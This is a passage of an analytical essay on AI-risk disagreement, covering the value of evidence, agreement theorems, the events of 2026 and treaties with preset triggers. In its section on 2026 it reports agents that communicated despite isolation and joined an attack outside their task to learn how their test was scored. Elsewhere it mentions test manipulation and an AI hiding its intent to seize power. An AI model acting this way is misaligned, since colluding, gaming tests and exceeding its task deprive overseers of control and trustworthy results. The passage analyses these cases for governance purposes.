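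Now suppose governments hold a trial inspection that will show for certain whether inspectors can find a hidden run. If they can, Grace will support the regime and come out ahead by 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If they can't, she will go on opposing it and lose nothing. The trial is therefore worth

0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

to her, or three-quarters of the regime's certain costs. If the trial gave the wrong answer one time in five, it would be worth about 0.42.

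The trial's value also depends on what people care about. Someone with Grace's beliefs and Carol's values would count 11 against the regime. She would oppose it even if q were 0.4, so the trial would be worth nothing to her, although she would learn as much from it as Grace would.

One can also measure evidence by how much it should change beliefs. The best question in the 2023 collaboration was disappointing by that measure, since Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. But Grace is already close to changing her mind, so a fairly modest finding could be enough. Evidence is usually more useful to people like her than to the committed opponents who take part in debates.

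### Two theorems about agreement

There are mathematical reasons to expect rational people to agree about facts eventually. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities, then learn different things and revise their probabilities correctly. He proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

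Suppose two inspectors each think there is a 50% chance that a site is hiding a training run. Each then hears from a different informant who is right 80% of the time. One inspector hears that there is a hidden run and raises her estimate to 80%, while the other hears that there isn't and lowers his to 20%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other heard. The two reports cancel out, so both inspectors go back to 50% without discussing their evidence. Aaronson proved in 2005 that people who meet Aumann's conditions can nearly agree after a fairly short exchange, however much each of them knows.

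The participants in the 2023 collaboration knew each other's estimates and argued for eight weeks, but they hardly changed their own. Aumann's assumptions probably don't describe them. People who disagree about AI may have started with different probabilities, for instance because one compares AI to earlier technologies and another to a new species. They also may not think their opponents have revised their beliefs correctly. If a sceptic hears that a safety researcher puts the risk at 25%, she may conclude that he has spent too long among people who agree with him, rather than that he knows something she doesn't.

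In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about people who start with different probabilities but agree on which events have zero probability. If they keep observing the same things, each should be certain that their forecasts of all future events will become arbitrarily close. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and the forecasts can move apart first.

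Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will try to seize power, and another thinks there is a 0.1% chance. They agree that a certain kind of incident is ten times as likely if it will. If such incidents happen independently, their estimates change like this:

| Incidents so far | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
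| 1 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
| 2 | 96% | 9% | 87 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 91% | 9 |

The first two incidents push them further apart, even though they interpret both in the same way. They nearly agree after the fourth, but by then it may be too late. Years without incidents would also bring them together slowly. If such a year is 90% as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, the worried person would need about 30 of them to lower their probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to 1%.

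The theorem also assumes that people see the same evidence, but labs keep most of their records private, and two people who read the same record may describe it differently. An AI that was waiting for a chance to take power might also look just like a safe one until it had that chance.

### Ten disputed questions

The table sorts some of the main disputes by when evidence could settle them.

| When evidence could settle it | Question | What would settle it |
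|---|---|---|
| Soon | Can inspectors find a hidden training run? | One team hides chips and another looks for them |
| Soon | How much is AI speeding up AI research? | Evaluators get full access to several leading labs |
| Soon | How much computing power does a near-frontier model need? | Labs show auditors their training records |
| Only by trying | Would a rival state comply with a treaty? | States sign one and check on each other |
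| Only by trying | Would a pause make AI safer? | Developers pause and then resume |
| Only by trying | Would inspectors abuse their powers? | A regime operates for many years |
| Too late | Would superintelligence escape human control? | Someone builds it |
| Too late | Could people regain control if it did? | They lose control and try |
| Never | How much should future people count? | No observation |
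| Never | How bad is permanent tyranny compared with extinction? | No observation |

The questions that evidence could settle soon are mostly about q and how fast AI is improving. Governments can also test some of the other questions on a small scale. For example, the United States and China could stop training at a few named sites for three months and let each other check that they had stopped. This test of compliance would require little of either country, but it would be weak because neither would gain much by cheating for such a short time.

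Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the two governments, which would rely heavily on verification because the governments don't trust each other. A trial inspection could show whether inspectors were good enough to verify the halt, but not whether a government would one day openly withdraw from it.

No observation can show how much future people should count, but people's values can still change. Someone who had never thought about the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone might change her mind after reading Parfit.

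### Who changed their minds in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of warning many sceptics had said they were waiting for, so people's reactions to it are a rough test of how far evidence can change minds. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart managed to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the software would score their test, not to steal the answers. Some recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

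People could accept all of this and still draw different conclusions. A worried reader would notice that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for. A sceptic would notice that the agents were trying to pass a test, that many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and that nothing suggests they wanted power.

In September Amodei said that the incident and AI's growing ability to build better AI had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

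These were mainly changes of policy. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so they already believed AI could be extremely dangerous. They seem to have changed their views on how soon the danger will come and what they are prepared to ask for. The policy changes are also limited, since Amodei still rejects a pause.

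Patel and the forecasting group Sentinel both now expect superhuman AI sooner than they used to. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He was impressed by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics, and by signs that it is speeding up AI research. He cites Anthropic's estimate that by August its Claude models were leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

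Some forecasters have moved their AI timelines both later and earlier, whereas one who only ever moves in one direction may be following a trend or a crowd. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo moved his median date from 2028 in April 2025 to about 2030 by that November, because progress seemed slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), months before the break-in, he moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

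Sacks kept the same policy. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies in September to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption from competition law or a system of government approval. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. After Amodei's November proposals, he complained of "regulatory capture", because big labs can absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small companies.

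None of these reasons depends on AI being safe, so more evidence of danger needn't change Sacks's mind, but evidence about liability might. From 9 December 2026, European law makes software producers strictly liable for defects, so researchers will be able to study whether this makes AI companies more careful. The research will take years, and it can't show whether liability would prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

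Other critics accept the danger but disagree about who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the current race among barely regulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks Amodei already has too much power. Proof that AI is more dangerous than he thinks would presumably make him object more strongly.

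The American government has moved only slightly toward regulating AI. In mid-September Trump said no regulation was needed (Noah, 2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*). Two weeks later the labs signed their voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

People can rationally change their beliefs about AI and still support the same policy. Someone who thinks inspectors would never have noticed those agents may raise p after the break-in but has little reason to raise d, the part of the risk that a regime would remove. People can also change which policy they support without becoming more worried. A lab leader who had wanted to slow down, but thought competitors would refuse, might speak up once Altman and Musk had agreed.

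The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of whether evidence changes people's views, because the break-in, the mathematical results and the acceleration of AI research all came within a few months. It is hard to know which of them changed people's views, or how much people's own interests did. As Karpf points out, Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

### Bargaining and fair procedures

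Koçak and colleagues suggest addressing disagreements about present facts by collecting data, those about other beliefs with critical tests, and those about definitions through translation. People who disagree about values may have to bargain or accept a partial settlement.

Bargaining works best when the two sides care most about different things. Suppose the United States mainly wants to keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories, and Sierra Leone mainly wants access to medical AI. A treaty that relied on power meters instead of inspectors, and gave poorer members access to existing models, could suit both governments without either changing its values.

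Some values are hard to trade for money. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Israelis and Palestinians about peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred. Adding money to the deal made people who held these values more hostile to it. They were less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. If a government sees foreign inspectors as an affront to its independence, offering to pay for the inspections could make matters worse, and a rival might get further by opening its own laboratories first.

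People who disagree about a decision may still agree on how to make it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found that Chicago residents' views of the law depended more on how fairly they thought the police and courts had treated them than on whether they got what they wanted. Governments might similarly accept an AI rule they voted against, but they would first have to agree on what makes a vote fair. Sierra Leone would probably prefer one vote for each country, but the United States, which lost the vote on the UN's scientific panel, probably wouldn't.

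### Agreements with preset triggers

People with different forecasts can sometimes accept the same treaty if its strictest rules take effect only when a specified event occurs. Wagman proposes this for the United States and China. They would agree on warning signs and on what each country must slow down or stop when those signs appear, instead of negotiating how fast AI should develop. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. She wants the restrictions to take effect before a model acquires a dangerous capability. In an earlier article, Wagman (2026) described waiting until after a catastrophe to start governing AI as "surrender".

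Wagman thinks the two governments need only agree that neither benefits from losing control of AI or from catastrophic biological and cyber attacks. She doesn't expect them to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI. Other work gives her view some support. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds that authorities with no shared ideology of regulation increasingly want testing for the same four dangers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes early-warning thresholds for models that approach agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without human help. IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where an American think tank presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early signs of lost control.

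Suppose Iris thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will become dangerous within five years, and Hugh thinks there is a 5% chance. They agree that a halt would cost 8 and that, if AI did become dangerous, the halt would prevent harm worth 20. The table gives the net benefit each of them would expect from four policies.

| Policy | Iris | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 4 | −7 |
| Halt if a perfectly reliable trigger goes off | 7.2 | 0.6 |
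| The same, but the trigger misses half of real dangers | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| The same, but the trigger misses nothing and has a 10% chance of a false alarm if there is no danger | 6.9 | −0.2 |

Hugh and Iris disagree about an immediate halt, but both would accept a halt that starts only if a reliable trigger detects danger. Hugh doesn't expect the trigger to go off, so he gives up almost nothing by agreeing. Iris even prefers this to halting now, because it avoids an unnecessary halt if she turns out to be wrong. But she would rather halt immediately if the trigger misses half of real dangers, and Hugh will refuse to sign if it goes off too easily.

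A dispute over the trigger can also bring back a disagreement about values. Suppose Iris and Hugh come to agree that the chance of danger is 20%, but Hugh now values the prevented harm at only 10, because he doesn't count future generations. They have to choose between a sensitive trigger, which would catch 90% of real dangers with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a less sensitive one, which would catch 60% with a 2% chance of a false alarm. Iris prefers the sensitive trigger, which is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1.3 for the less sensitive one. Hugh would accept only the less sensitive trigger, which is worth 0.1 to him, because the sensitive one is worth −0.3. They could spend months arguing about test scores when their disagreement is about whether to count future generations.

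Vague wording can hide the same conflict. Wagman's brakes would apply when AI approaches a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up, and people with different values will disagree about when safeguards are good enough. A numerical limit would be clearer, but governments may already know roughly how close labs are to it. If the treaty required a slowdown once AI led 20% of a lab's research, Anthropic would have passed the limit by August on its own figures, and signing would mean slowing down at once. Hugh would then have the same reason to refuse the treaty as he had to refuse an immediate halt. People can therefore agree on a trigger most easily while they still disagree about whether it will ever be reached.

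Someone also has to decide whether the trigger condition has been met. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure that let a participant restore United Nations sanctions without risk of a veto. The United States tried to use it in 2020, but most members of the Security Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognize the result.
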